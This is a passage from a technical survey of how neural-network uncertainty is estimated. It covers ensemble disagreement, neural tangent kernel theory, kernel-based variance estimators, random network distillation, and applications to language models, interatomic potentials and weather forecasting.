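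The evidence that real networks contain hidden ensembles is weaker. Kirsch searched one wide MNIST network for ten overlapping parts that each fitted the training data and differed from one another as much as possible. The parts disagreed about as much as ten separately trained networks. But because the search selected for differences, it would tend to find parts that disagreed whether or not they had functioned as an ensemble in the network. Kirsch accepts that the results are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it.

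Kirsch also connects the decline to the NTK limit, where he says all initialisations reach the same function. This is true of networks that start from the zero function and of feature-learning limits, but not of the ordinary NTK limit, where the variance tends to σ²(x). The ordinary NTK theory therefore does not predict a collapse.

The decline is not universal either. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that epistemic uncertainty fell with model size in vision transformers, but in ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, it stayed flat or rose depending on the estimation method. These experiments on model size used approximate Bayesian methods such as dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time, so they do not measure the variance over initialisations.

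### Disagreement in language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) made the most extensive measurements on language models in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They compared pairs of models of the same size from several public families and from a set of small models that they trained themselves. They measured the spread, which is the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble that averages their log-probabilities. The spread corresponds to σ² for squared error, and it is zero when all members agree.

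The spread fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent between 0.08 and 0.20 depending on the family, so ten times as many parameters reduced it by between 17% and 37%. At fixed depth the number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so a variance proportional to 1/n would correspond to an exponent of 0.5 and a reduction of 68%. The observed decline is much slower than the feature-learning theory suggests for very wide networks, while the NTK limit would give no decline. This is not a clean test of either theory, because depth and training recipes also vary within the families and the training sets are enormous compared with the widths. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues relate the slow decline to the hardest tokens, on which models of all sizes keep disagreeing, but say the mechanism is unknown.

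They also compared the spread with the error that all members share, measured as the ensemble's remaining avoidable loss. In every family, the shared error fell faster with size than the spread did, so the spread shrank in absolute terms but made up a growing share of the models' total avoidable loss. The size of this share depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is in principle, but the exponents for the spread do not.

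Once the small models had seen about 25 bytes of text per parameter, more training data changed the spread little. The spread was higher on specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, than on ordinary web text, but it was still lower for larger models.

### Members that share pretrained weights

Training a large language model many times from scratch is expensive, so a cheaper ensemble starts several runs from one partly trained model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how much disagreement this loses. They branched their small models at different points, gave each branch the remaining data in a different order and compared the spread with that of fully independent runs. If a fraction s of the training is shared, the fraction of the spread lost is approximately

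0.857 × s^0.445.

| Share of training in common | Spread lost, from the fitted formula |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 82% |

A short period of shared training removes a substantial part of the disagreement, and varying the data order cannot make up for this. In fully independent runs, varying both the data order and the starting weights increased the spread by only about 4% over varying the starting weights alone.

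The kernel picture explains this loss of diversity. Branches from one checkpoint start with the same function and the same tangent kernel. If each branch stayed close to its first-order expansion and trained on all the data at once, both functional and kernel noise would be zero, and the members would be identical. Only the order of the data and the movement of the features can make them differ.

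In many ensembles of large models, the members share even more. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small low-rank correction to its pretrained weights, which stay fixed. Pairs of LoRA models that branched after 62.5% of the training had a spread two to four times smaller than pairs that branched from the same checkpoint and trained all their weights. Even when the rank of the correction was half the width of the model, the LoRA pairs had less than half the spread of the fully trained pairs. A LoRA ensemble therefore measures how much the fine-tuning could have varied given the pretrained model, and leaves out nearly all the uncertainty about the pretrained model itself.

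A penalty that pushes the ensemble members apart increased their spread at every size that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, but it also made the individual models worse. The two effects largely cancelled in the ensemble's loss.

Rosso and colleagues found a related insensitivity in Phi-2, a pretrained language model. They estimated its uncertainty from an approximate posterior over the LoRA weights, and the estimate stayed flat as they increased the amount of fine-tuning data. They attribute this to the pretraining data far outweighing anything added afterwards. Epistemic uncertainty about the fine-tuning task should shrink as the model sees more examples of it, so either the model had already learned the task in pretraining or the estimate doesn't measure what it still has to learn.

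## Computing the variance from one network's kernel

Training a large model several times takes a lot of compute, and copies that share pretrained weights disagree much less. The closed-form variance can be computed without training an ensemble, because it depends only on the kernels and the training inputs, and the gradients of a single network are enough to estimate the tangent kernel. The main difficulty is inverting the N×N matrix Θ(X,X), which the formula requires.

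### The cost of a direct solve

Θ(X,X) has a row and a column for every training example, so its memory grows as N² and the time to solve a linear system with it grows as N³. For 50,000 images, it has 2.5 billion entries, or 20 GB in double precision, and factorising it takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations, which a modern GPU can do within minutes. For the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, the matrix takes up 13 TB and the factorisation needs about 17,000 times as many operations. An ensemble requires M trainings, and the compute for each grows only in proportion to N if the number of passes through the data stays the same.

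Computing the entries of the kernel matrix can take more computation than solving the linear system that uses it. For a fully connected network, each pair of inputs requires only a short recursion. A convolutional network that averages over pixel positions before its output requires the covariance between every position in one image and every position in the other. For two images of 32×32 pixels, that is about a million covariances per layer.

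Neural Tangents, a Python library that Novak and colleagues released in 2019, automates the direct computation. The user lists the layers of an architecture, and the library returns K and Θ for its infinitely wide version, along with the closed-form mean and covariance of the trained networks. It can also compute the tangent kernel of a particular finite network. The outputs of a finite network are not independent, so with ten classes the kernel matrix has 10N rows instead of N, and using it takes 100 times the memory and 1,000 times the time.

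Gradient descent can replace the linear solve. A wide network initialised to the zero function and trained on targets T converges to Θ(x,X)Θ(X,X)⁻¹T, so training applies the inverse without computing it explicitly. Most methods based on this result estimate the NTKGP variance, Θ(x,x) − Θ(x,X)Θ(X,X)⁻¹Θ(X,x), or the same expression with another kernel, rather than the variance of an ordinary ensemble.

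### Singular vectors as targets

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues estimate the NTKGP variance with observation noise τ². Its expensive part is Q_τ(x)Θ(X,x), where Q_τ(x) = Θ(x,X)(Θ(X,X) + τ²I)⁻¹. Let u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvectors of Θ(X,X) and λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … its eigenvalues. Because Θ(X,x) = (Θ(X,X) + τ²I)Q_τ(x)ᵀ, the variance becomes

Θ(x,x) − Σᵢ λᵢ(Q_τ(x)uᵢ)² − τ²‖Q_τ(x)‖².

Each Q_τ(x)uᵢ is the posterior mean at x for a made-up dataset whose targets are the N entries of uᵢ. One network can compute it, with the same weight penalty and target shift that give the ordinary posterior mean. The procedure is:

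1. Draw starting weights θ₀ and compute the Jacobian J, the matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇f(xᵢ,θ₀) at the training inputs. Since Θ(X,X) = JJᵀ, the left singular vectors of J are the uᵢ, and its squared singular values are the λᵢ.
2. For each of the m leading singular vectors, train a network from θ₀ on the targets uᵢ + f₀(X), with the penalty that corresponds to τ².
3. At a test input x, subtract f₀(x) from the output of each network. The result, pᵢ(x), estimates Q_τ(x)uᵢ.
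4. Take Θ(x,x), which is the squared length of ∇f(x,θ₀), and subtract λᵢpᵢ(x)² for every i up to m.

The procedure leaves out the formula's last term, the noise term, and every singular vector beyond the first m. The exact formula subtracts both, so the result is an upper bound on the variance. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that the noise term is at most τ² at a training input and at most Θ(x,x)/4 at any other input. In the one-point example with τ² = 0.5, the bound is 0.720 at the training input, where the exact variance is 0.400. At 60°, the bound is 1.716 and the exact variance is 1.645. Anyone who needs the exact value can estimate the noise term by training more networks on pure noise of variance τ² and averaging the squares of their outputs.

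Without noise, the exact variance at every training input is zero. But with only m singular vectors, the average variance over the training inputs is the sum of the omitted eigenvalues divided by N, so a few vectors are enough only if the eigenvalues fall quickly.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested the method on a regression problem with one input variable, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. They trained one network for the mean and five for the variance, and judged the method by how closely its plot resembled that of the exact posterior. They found the singular vectors by decomposing the whole of J, which they say is infeasible for larger problems. Iterative methods would need only products of J with a vector, which standard software computes without storing J, but the researchers left these methods to future work. It is therefore unknown how many networks a large image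 dataset would need.

Training five predictor networks takes as much compute as training an ensemble of five. The ensemble's variance estimate is right on average but very noisy with only five members. The predictor networks don't have this sampling error, because they all start from the same weights and have fixed targets. However, their estimate is too high by whatever the omitted terms contribute, and it depends on the tangent kernel of one random initialisation.

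### Kernel values as targets

Contextual similarity distillation, which Zanger and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs only one additional model. Suppose that the test input x* is known in advance. Train a network that starts near zero on the targets Θ(X,x*), so that each training input's target is its kernel value with x*. After training, the network's prediction at x* is

Θ(x*,X)Θ(X,X)⁻¹Θ(X,x*),

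which is exactly the term that required the inverse. Subtracting it from Θ(x*,x*) gives the NTKGP variance. In the one-point example at 60°, the target at x₁ is 0.942, the trained network predicts 0.471 × 0.942 = 0.444 at x*, and the variance is 2 − 0.444 = 1.556.

This would require a new network for every test input. Zanger and colleagues avoid that by giving the model a second input, the context c, which determines the targets. The model g(x,c) learns to output Θ(x,c) for training inputs x and many contexts c. For a new input x, the estimated variance is Θ(x,x) − g(x,x), which takes a single evaluation. They write g as an inner product a(x)·b(c) of two vectors, each the output of a network, so a batch of 256 inputs and 256 contexts provides 65,536 training pairs with little extra computation.

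The extension from one known test input to arbitrary contexts is approximate. It would be exact if training on one context had no effect on the predictions for any other, but then g would learn nothing about new contexts. Zanger and colleagues therefore accept some interference between contexts so that g can generalise. The contexts need no labels, so they can be the training inputs, altered copies of them, or unlabelled inputs from the domain where the model will be used. The last two choices improved the detection of unfamiliar images. The method also gave a useful exploration signal in a maze game.

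The derivation starts from the NTKGP variance, but the implementation does not compute it. To save time, Zanger and colleagues replace Θ in the targets with a kernel that uses only the gradients of the last layer of a randomly initialised network. This is the inner product of the activations in the last hidden layer, and in a wide network it tends to K rather than Θ. The model g still trains all its layers. If it were a wide network of the original architecture, its fit to these targets would be Q(x)K(X,x), and the estimated variance would be

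K(x,x) − Q(x)K(X,x).

At 60° in the one-point example, this is 0.713, much closer to the ordinary ensemble's 0.648 than to the NTKGP value of 1.556. The shortcut may therefore bring the method closer to the disagreement among ordinary networks.

In their experiments, the last hidden layer has 256 units, so its activations are vectors with 256 entries. Tens of thousands of training images will usually span all 256 dimensions, and the exact posterior variance under the last-layer kernel is then zero at every input, even one unlike the training data. The method's positive variances must therefore come from g failing to reproduce the kernel on inputs unlike its training data. Random network distillation similarly uses the error in imitating a fixed random network as its measure of uncertainty.

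### Linear models around a trained network

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from one trained network with weights θ̂ and replace it by its first-order expansion around those weights:

f̃(x,θ) = f(x,θ̂) + ∇f(x,θ̂)·(θ − θ̂).

They then build an ensemble of such expansions:

1. Draw starting weights θ̂ + z, where the entries of z are independent normal draws with standard deviation γ.
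2. Train f̃ on the original training data by gradient descent. The gradients ∇f(x,θ̂) stay fixed throughout.
3. Repeat this for each member, ten times in most of their experiments, and take the mean and variance of the outputs.

Each member is a linear model whose inputs are the gradients ∇f(x,θ̂). As in any linear model, training cannot change the part of z that is orthogonal to the gradients at all the training inputs, so that part stays random. Let Θ̂(x,x′) = ∇f(x,θ̂)·∇f(x′,θ̂) be the empirical tangent kernel of the trained network. The variance of the ensemble for squared error is

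γ²[Θ̂(x,x) − Θ̂(x,X)Θ̂(X,X)⁻¹Θ̂(X,x)].

The members' initial functions have covariance γ²Θ̂, and training also updates them through the kernel Θ̂. This avoids the mismatch between K and Θ, so each member is an exact draw from a posterior without any added random function.

The constant γ only scales the variance, so one can train the members with a small γ, so that gradient descent converges quickly, and choose the final scale afterwards on held-out data. Wilson and colleagues pick the value that makes the prediction intervals cover the right fraction of the held-out targets. They prefer gradient descent to the direct formula partly because the formula takes a lot of computation and partly because Θ̂(X,X) is badly conditioned, so rounding errors grow large when solving the linear system.

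They compared the method with deep ensembles of ten networks on nine standard tabular regression datasets. Four of the datasets show the range of results. The score is the negative log-likelihood of the test targets, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Time, linear models | Time, deep ensemble | Score, linear models | Score, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.15 s | 102 s | −2.40 | −1.65 |
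| Kin8nm | 0.26 s | 74 s | −0.80 | −0.91 |
| Protein | 1.4 s | 1,015 s | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Song | 92 s | 2,563 s | 0.65 | 0.18 |

The times leave out the training of the original network. On MNIST digits, the ten linear models took 106 seconds and the ensemble took 2,845, about 27 times as long. Adding the 257 seconds spent training the original network lowers the ratio to about 8. The very short times in the table also depend on storing the Jacobian of the whole training set in memory, which was possible for every dataset except Song.

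The deep ensemble had the better log-likelihood on six of the nine datasets, though the difference on Protein was negligible. The linear models had equal or lower calibration error on eight of the nine. Calibration error measures how far the actual coverage of the prediction intervals is from their nominal coverage. Wilson and colleagues chose γ to minimise this error on held-out data, so the calibration result is less surprising than the log-likelihood result. The ensemble members also predicted a separate noise variance for each input, while the linear models used one rescaled variance for both noise and epistemic uncertainty.

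For classifiers, Wilson and colleagues measured the variance of the highest predicted class probability. With a 50-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the median variance for the linear models was 0.18 on both misclassified images and images from a different dataset. For the deep ensemble, it was 0.12 on misclassified images and 0.11 on images from the other dataset. Both methods had a median variance of almost zero on correctly classified images.

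The theorem does not cover these classifiers, because cross-entropy may have no minimum at finite weights. It also assumes that the gradients at the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires more weights than training outputs. LeNet, the small convolutional network in several of the image tests, has about 40,000 weights, but fitting ten outputs on 50,000 images imposes 500,000 conditions. This leaves few or no ways to change the weights without changing the training outputs, so fully trained ensemble members would nearly coincide. The disagreement in those tests is probably due at least partly to unfinished training. This fits the reported finding that stopping at a somewhat higher training loss improved the detection of unfamiliar images.

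### Kernels before and after training

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues take gradients at the random starting weights, as does contextual similarity distillation, while Wilson and colleagues take them at the trained weights. In the NTK limit the choice makes no difference, because the kernel doesn't change during training, but at practical widths each choice has a drawback.

The kernel at initialisation contains nothing the network has learned, so two photographs that the trained network treats as unrelated may have similar gradients at the start because their pixels are similar. A single finite network also provides only one noisy draw of the kernel. The advantage of this kernel is that it doesn't depend on the labels, so the variance still corresponds to a prior fixed before seeing them.

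Wilson and colleagues report that the networks of He and colleagues, whose theory uses the infinite-width kernel, greatly underestimated the uncertainty on a toy problem with targets from y = x³. They attribute this to the kernel being a poor approximation in practice. The scale of the prior is another possible reason, because the targets reach about ±64 and a prior with outputs of order one would give intervals that are too narrow with any kernel.

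The trained kernel includes learned features, but it depends on the targets. In the ReLU network, each hidden unit's contribution to the kernel contains the square of its output weight, so units that training has strengthened count for more. Computing the variance from this kernel therefore uses the data twice, once to choose the kernel and again to condition on the training set.

All the linear models also share the features of one trained network. If training made those features insensitive to something that matters for unfamiliar inputs, every member is largely insensitive to it too. The variance covers solutions near that one network but leaves out the differences between networks that learned different features. Similarly, an ensemble of fine-tuned models leaves out the uncertainty about the pretrained weights. Wilson and colleagues also tried sampling around each of several trained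 networks, which separated correct from incorrect predictions very well but loses most of the saving in computation.

Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, defend the trained kernel by citing other researchers' experiments, in which the kernel changes quickly during a short early phase of training and then settles. After that, the first-order expansion describes the rest of training well. An expansion around the starting weights misses the early phase. This evidence supports using the trained kernel to describe how one network would respond to slightly different data, but not how much independently trained networks disagree.

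### Interatomic potentials

An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and, by differentiation, the force on each atom. Neural networks can learn to do this from quantum-chemical calculations and are then much faster to run than those calculations, but their errors grow on arrangements unlike the training data. Each new training label requires another slow calculation, so it helps to choose the arrangements carefully.

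Ananth and Yue (2026), in *AdaptNTK*, measure the uncertainty of an arrangement x from the gradient h(x) of the predicted energy with respect to the trained network's weights:

U(x) = λ h(x)ᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹h(x), where F = Σᵢ h(xᵢ)h(xᵢ)ᵀ.

This equals the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ̂ and noise variance λ. The matrix to invert now has one row per weight, regardless of the number of training examples. Their network has 724,240 weights, so they multiply every gradient by a fixed random matrix that compresses it to 512 numbers and approximately preserves inner products. The largest matrix to invert is then 512×512. They prove that how large the compressed vector must be depends on the effective number of directions in the training gradients, which may be far smaller than the number of weights. Sizes from 128 to 2,048 gave about the same final error.

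Because U does not depend on the labels once the gradients are fixed, it can be updated as soon as an arrangement is chosen, before anyone calculates its energy:

U_new(x) = U(x) − C(x,x′)²/(λ + U(x′)).

Here x′ is the chosen arrangement and C(x,x′) = λ h(x)ᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹h(x′) is the posterior covariance between x and x′. The update lowers the uncertainty of arrangements similar to x′, so the next choice is likely to be different. A conventional ensemble would need retraining to account for x′.

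On held-out arrangements of four small molecules, the rank correlation between uncertainty and force error was 0.68 for this method and 0.64 for an ensemble of three networks. Two methods that need less compute, sampling from around one solution and switching off random units, reached 0.46 and 0.35. To predict forces during chemical reactions, Ananth and Yue started with 50 labelled arrangements and added 50 at a time. Their method needed about 450 labels to reach an error that the ensemble reached with nearly 1,000. With 1,000 labels, its error was about 1.2 kcal/mol/Å, compared with about 3 when they chose each batch of 50 without the updates. In the reported timing run, their method took 2,423 seconds and the ensemble took 6,225.

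An ensemble of three networks is a weak baseline. For a single output, its variance estimate has a relative standard error of 100%, although averaging over the force components reduces this. Ananth and Yue also did not compare their method with approaches that deliberately choose diverse batches, and they say that their results do not show that it is better than those approaches.

### Weather forecasts

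Most neural weather models give a single forecast with no indication of its reliability, and retraining them several times is impractical. Miñoza, Laylo and Ibañez (2026), in *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels*, compute a posterior variance from the last-layer features of four frozen models: FourCastNetV2, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and AIFS. They reduce each forecast's features to a few statistics per channel and condition the posterior on 100 dates from 2021, most of them three days before a flood or storm. They then multiply the standard deviation by a constant, chosen separately for each variable and lead time, so that 90% of the true values fall inside the 90% intervals.

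To keep the computation stable, both versions of the method retain only a few directions of the feature space. One uses singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the features vary most. The other uses independent component analysis to look for directions with strongly non-Gaussian values, because rare weather may show up there.

They compared both versions with split conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out dates to set one interval width per variable. For AIFS, the mean standard deviation of the 24-hour temperature forecast was 1.98 K with singular value decomposition, 2.12 K with independent component analysis and 2.86 K with conformal prediction. The better of the two kernel versions was narrower than conformal prediction in 81% of 284 valid comparisons.

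Singular value decomposition gave the narrowest intervals, and they varied little from one event to another. Independent component analysis gave intervals that widened for severe storms, but their width was only weakly related to the error. The best rank correlations, for AIFS, were between 0.25 and 0.33. The method also fails when it retains too many directions. With 100 directions for FourCastNetV2, the posterior correction removed 92% of the prior variance, leaving little to distinguish one forecast from another. With ten or fewer, it removed less than 15%.

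The posterior in this design conditions on the 100 dates, not on the decades of weather that the models trained on. An ordinary calm day may therefore count as unfamiliar because the calibration dates came from the days before disasters. The variance measures distance from the calibration set in the model's features. This distance is related to epistemic uncertainty about the forecast but can differ from it considerably.

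### Separating scarce data from noisy labels

Nodet and George ask whether a prediction is uncertain because of scarce data, which calls for more examples, or noisy labels, which call for better labels or more informative inputs. They linearise a trained network around its weights and apply two classical regression variance formulas to its gradients. Both formulas estimate how much the prediction would change if one collected the training data again, not how much it would change with a different random initialisation.

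The estimator for scarce data assumes the same noise everywhere and uses the average squared training error as the noise variance. The estimator for noisy labels uses each example's own error, divided by one minus its leverage, which measures how strongly the example determines its own prediction. Suppose the inputs fall into two groups that share no features, and the model predicts the average label in each group. Group A has 100 examples with noise variance 1, and group B has 10 examples with noise variance 0.01.

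| Group | Scarce-data estimator | Noisy-label estimator |
|---|---|---|
| A: 100 noisy examples | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| B: 10 precise examples | 0.090 | 0.001 |

The scarce-data estimator is ten times higher for group B, which has few examples, and the noisy-label estimator is nine times higher for group A. To apply the formulas to deep networks, Nodet and George approximate the large matrix of gradients layer by layer. In a regression on California house prices, they use the estimators to identify the districts where uncertainty comes from noise and those far from the training data.

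Both estimators depend on training errors, so they are zero everywhere for a network that fits its targets exactly. Far from the data, they also differ from a posterior variance. Let s be the total squared length of the training gradients along a given direction in gradient space, and let λ be the strength of the penalty on the weights. The scarce-data estimator weights this direction by s/(s+λ)², while the posterior variance in AdaptNTK weights it by λ/(s+λ). When no training gradient has a component in that direction, s is zero, so the first weight is zero and the second is at its maximum. A penalised regression gives the same answer in a direction without data each time the data are collected again, so its variance there is zero. The estimators of Nodet and George can therefore find regions that the data cover thinly, but they do not detect inputs that are entirely new.

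## Random network distillation as an estimate of ensemble variance

Random network distillation (RND) estimates the ensemble variance with one trained network, without computing a kernel. It trains that network to imitate another with random weights, and treats a large remaining error as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced RND in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) as an exploration bonus for game-playing agents, and argued informally that this error resembles ensemble disagreement. Zanger and colleagues proved in 2026 that the two match in the NTK limit, up to a factor of two. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* extends RND to predictions of long-term reward.

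### The algorithm

1. Draw random weights for a target network g with H outputs, and never change them.
2. Draw separate random weights for a predictor network u, which also has H outputs.
3. Train u by gradient descent to minimise the squared difference between u(x) and g(x) on the training inputs. The labels play no part.
4. At a new input x, compute the squared difference between u(x) and g(x), summed or averaged over the outputs.

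Burda and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and a second digit, keeping the total number of images fixed, and measured its error on new images of the second digit. The error fell steadily as the second digit's share of the training images rose.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four reasons why a prediction can be wrong: the model has seen too few similar examples, the quantity to predict is random, the model cannot represent the answer or lacks necessary information, or optimisation misses the best fit. Only the lack of examples is epistemic uncertainty. RND avoids randomness because its target g is a deterministic function of x, and it avoids the limits of the model if the predictor can represent g. Unfinished optimisation can still add to the error.

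### The error after training

Suppose that u and g have a single output and the same architecture. Let uₜ be the predictor at time t and εₜ(x) = uₜ(x) − g(x) its error. Since g never changes, the error changes at the same rate as the predictor:

dεₜ(x)/dt = −ηΘ(x,X)εₜ(X)

This is the training equation of an ordinary wide network with all targets equal to zero. Its solution at convergence is

ε∞(x) = ε₀(x) − Q(x)ε₀(X).

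A member of an ordinary ensemble differs from the ensemble mean by f₀(x) − Q(x)f₀(X), so training acts on the starting error in RND exactly as it acts on the starting function in an ensemble. The starting error ε₀ = u₀ − g is the difference of two independent Gaussian processes with covariance K. Variances of independent quantities add even when one subtracts the quantities, so ε₀ has covariance 2K. After training, the error is a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance 2Σ(x,x′), where Σ is the covariance of the trained ensemble. In particular,

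E[ε∞(x)²] = 2σ²(x).

In the one-point example, the ensemble variance at 60° is 0.648 and the expected squared RND error is 1.296. The difference between two independently trained networks has the same distribution as the RND error, although RND trains only one network.

In Corollary 3.2, Zanger and colleagues state that the expected squared error equals the ensemble variance, without the factor of two, although their proof sketch divides by two. Their Theorem 3.4, which covers several outputs, has the correct factor of one half. The factor does not affect the ranking of inputs, but a standard deviation computed from the raw error is too large by a factor of √2. The corollary's equality does hold if the predictor starts from the zero function, because the target is then the only source of randomness.

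Burda and colleagues argued informally from the randomised prior functions of Osband and colleagues, in which each ensemble member is the sum of a fixed random function and a trainable one. If every training target is zero, the trainable function has to cancel the fixed one, which is distillation with the sign reversed. They therefore interpreted the RND error as the uncertainty in predicting a function that is zero everywhere. In the NTK limit, σ² does not depend on the targets, so the uncertainty about the zero function is the same as the uncertainty about any other function learned from the same inputs.

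### Many outputs from one network

A single squared error is a very noisy estimate of its average. With one output, ½ε∞(x)² falls below a tenth of σ²(x) about a quarter of the time. RND therefore uses networks with many outputs, or heads, which share all the hidden layers but have separate output weights. In the NTK limit, the errors of different heads do not rise and fall together despite the shared layers, for two reasons, one concerning the starting functions and the other concerning training.

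Before training, each head is a sum of the same hidden units, weighted by its own random weights. For fixed hidden weights, the heads are independent Gaussian functions with the same covariance. At finite width this covariance varies between random draws of the hidden weights, so the heads, though uncorrelated, tend to have outputs of large or small magnitude together. As the width grows, the covariance converges to K and the heads become independent.

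During training, a correction to head a changes head b in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. The output weights contribute nothing to this product, since each belongs to only one head. In the bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer, the hidden weights contribute

(2/n) cos φ Σⱼ vₐⱼ v_bⱼ, summed over the units active at both inputs,

where vₐⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to head a. The two weights in each product are independent with mean zero, so the sum divided by n goes to zero. At a single input, the standard deviation of this term is √(2/n), or 0.14 at a width of 100, whereas the corresponding value for a head's effect on itself is 2. Zanger and colleagues extend the argument to deeper networks layer by layer. Each head then depends only on its own starting values and its own targets, so the heads stay independent throughout training.

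With H heads, half the average squared error therefore follows the distribution

σ²(x) · χ²(H)/H.

The sample variance of M trained networks follows the same law with M − 1 in place of H, so H heads are as informative as H + 1 networks. The extra network is needed because the ensemble mean has to be estimated, whereas the RND error is known to have mean zero. A relative standard error of 10% requires 201 trained networks or a single predictor with 200 heads. Each additional head adds only one set of output weights to the predictor and one to the target. RND does not predict the labels, so an ordinary network must still be trained for that.

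### A target that gives a Bayesian posterior

The target can be a function drawn from a Gaussian process instead of an ordinary network. If that process has covariance k and is independent of the predictor's initial function, the initial error has covariance K + k. Choosing k = Θ − K makes this sum equal to Θ, so the error after training has the covariance of the NTKGP posterior, with no factor of two.

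For this target, Zanger and colleagues use the function δ(x) from the Bayesian ensembles of He and colleagues. This function has covariance Θ − K and is independent of u₀ in the NTK limit.

The trained error u − δ is, apart from the arbitrary sign of δ, a member of the ensemble of He and colleagues trained on targets that are all zero. It is a draw from the posterior centred on zero, and adding the posterior mean turns it into a draw from the posterior itself:

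1. Train a network to estimate the posterior mean Q(x)Y.
2. Train one Bayesian RND model with H heads on the same inputs.
3. Choose a head h at random and return Q(x)Y + εₕ(x).

Using the same head at every input gives a whole function drawn from the posterior, so the H heads give at most H independent functions. The method of He and colleagues requires training a new network for every draw. Computing the target for all heads takes one Jacobian-vector product, which standard libraries compute efficiently.

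The recipe requires an accurate mean, which an ordinary trained network does not provide. At 60° in the one-point example, the network's output deviates from Q(x)Y with a standard deviation of 0.805, and this error would shift all H samples in the same direction. The target shift of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues removes the random starting function, so a single network gives the mean.

| Angle from x₁ | Expected squared error, RND | Expected squared error, Bayesian RND |
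|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.060 | 0.165 |
| 60° | 1.296 | 1.556 |
| 90° | 1.848 | 1.949 |
| 120° | 2.014 | 1.998 |

### A bound that does not need wide networks

Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020) justified the same idea earlier, without the NTK, in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*. They fit networks to functions drawn from a prior and prove that the resulting uncertainty estimate is never smaller than the posterior uncertainty of an ideal Bayesian algorithm, and converges to zero as the data grow.

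Suppose g is drawn from a prior and training uses only the values of g at the inputs X. Among all predictions computed from those values, the posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error at x, and that error is the posterior variance. The posterior variance is therefore a lower bound on the expected squared error at x of any predictor trained on those values, whatever its architecture, width or training method.

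The bound also addresses an objection that Burda and colleagues raised against their own method. A sufficiently powerful optimiser might find a predictor that copies the target perfectly at every input, including unfamiliar ones, which would remove the signal. They responded with the digit experiment, in which ordinary gradient descent did not find such a predictor. The bound is more general because it applies to every optimiser, since none can recover values of g that the training data leave undetermined. But it guarantees nothing if the data determine g completely, which can happen when the target has few weights and the training set is large.

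The bound is conservative only for the prior from which the target is drawn. With an ordinary random network as the target, that prior is the NNGP. At 60°, the expected squared RND error is 1.296, which is above the NNGP posterior variance of 0.629 but below the NTKGP variance of 1.556. In the NTK limit, halving the error to match the ensemble variance still gives a conservative estimate for the NNGP prior, because the ensemble variance is never smaller than the NNGP posterior variance.

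Satisfying a one-sided bound is also weak evidence that an uncertainty estimate is good. An untrained predictor satisfies the bound, even though its large errors do not distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The theorem of Zanger and colleagues gives the exact size of the error but requires much stronger assumptions about the networks.

### The numerical test

Zanger and colleagues tested both equivalences on two-layer networks with the SiLU activation, ρ(u) = u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), a smooth function similar to the ReLU. They drew 10 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs from a three-dimensional standard normal distribution. The ensemble had 512 networks trained on a simple function of the three coordinates, and the RND model was a single network with 512 heads. They trained all the networks with full-batch gradient descent.

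The average squared difference between the ensemble variance and the RND estimate fell steeply as the networks widened, for both the ordinary and the Bayesian versions. At individual test points, the two estimates also became more strongly correlated and closer in scale. They would still differ somewhat at infinite width, because each estimate has a relative standard error of about 6% with 512 heads or networks, so two independent estimates of the same variance would typically differ by about 9%.

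The test is a good check of the algebra, and it suggests that the limit is relevant at practical widths when the training set is tiny. It gives little indication of the width needed for thousands of images, because the gap between a network and its linear approximation grows with the number of training points. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, 2026) reports that RND detected unfamiliar images about as well as an ensemble of 15 networks. This is evidence that RND is useful, but two scores can detect unfamiliar images equally well and still disagree on individual inputs.

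### Where the equivalence fails

The theorem assumes that the target, the predictor and the ensemble members share one architecture. Burda and colleagues require only that the predictor can represent the target. If the architectures differ, the target's starting covariance differs from K, and half the expected squared error is the average of two variances, one for the predictor's starting function and one for the target. Multiplying the target by a constant a changes the expected squared error to (1 + a²)σ²(x), which preserves the ranking of inputs. A different kind of target can change the ranking. With a random linear function as the target in the one-point example, half the expected squared error at 60° rises from 0.648 to 0.70, while at 180° it stays at 1.

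The equivalence also holds under early stopping if the ensemble and the RND predictor stop at the same training time t. Both then follow the same formulas with Qₜ(x) in place of Q(x), so half the expected squared RND error still matches the ensemble variance. If only the RND predictor stops early, its error is still positive at the training inputs, where a fully trained ensemble has zero variance. This mismatch can easily arise when RND is used alongside a fully trained network, because the two training runs may differ in length or learning rate.

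At finite width, the ensemble variance includes the kernel noise Vᶜ, which depends on the labels. The RND error lacks this term because RND does not use the labels. For example, with a target of 10 and a width of 100, the ensemble variance at 60° is about 1.09, while half the expected squared RND error is about 0.65.

Another difference works in the opposite direction. Real networks of moderate width probably remove more of their initial function in training than the infinite-width theory predicts. The RND predictor can also remove its own initial function, but not the random target, which belongs to another network. At such widths, half the squared RND error may therefore be larger than the ensemble variance.

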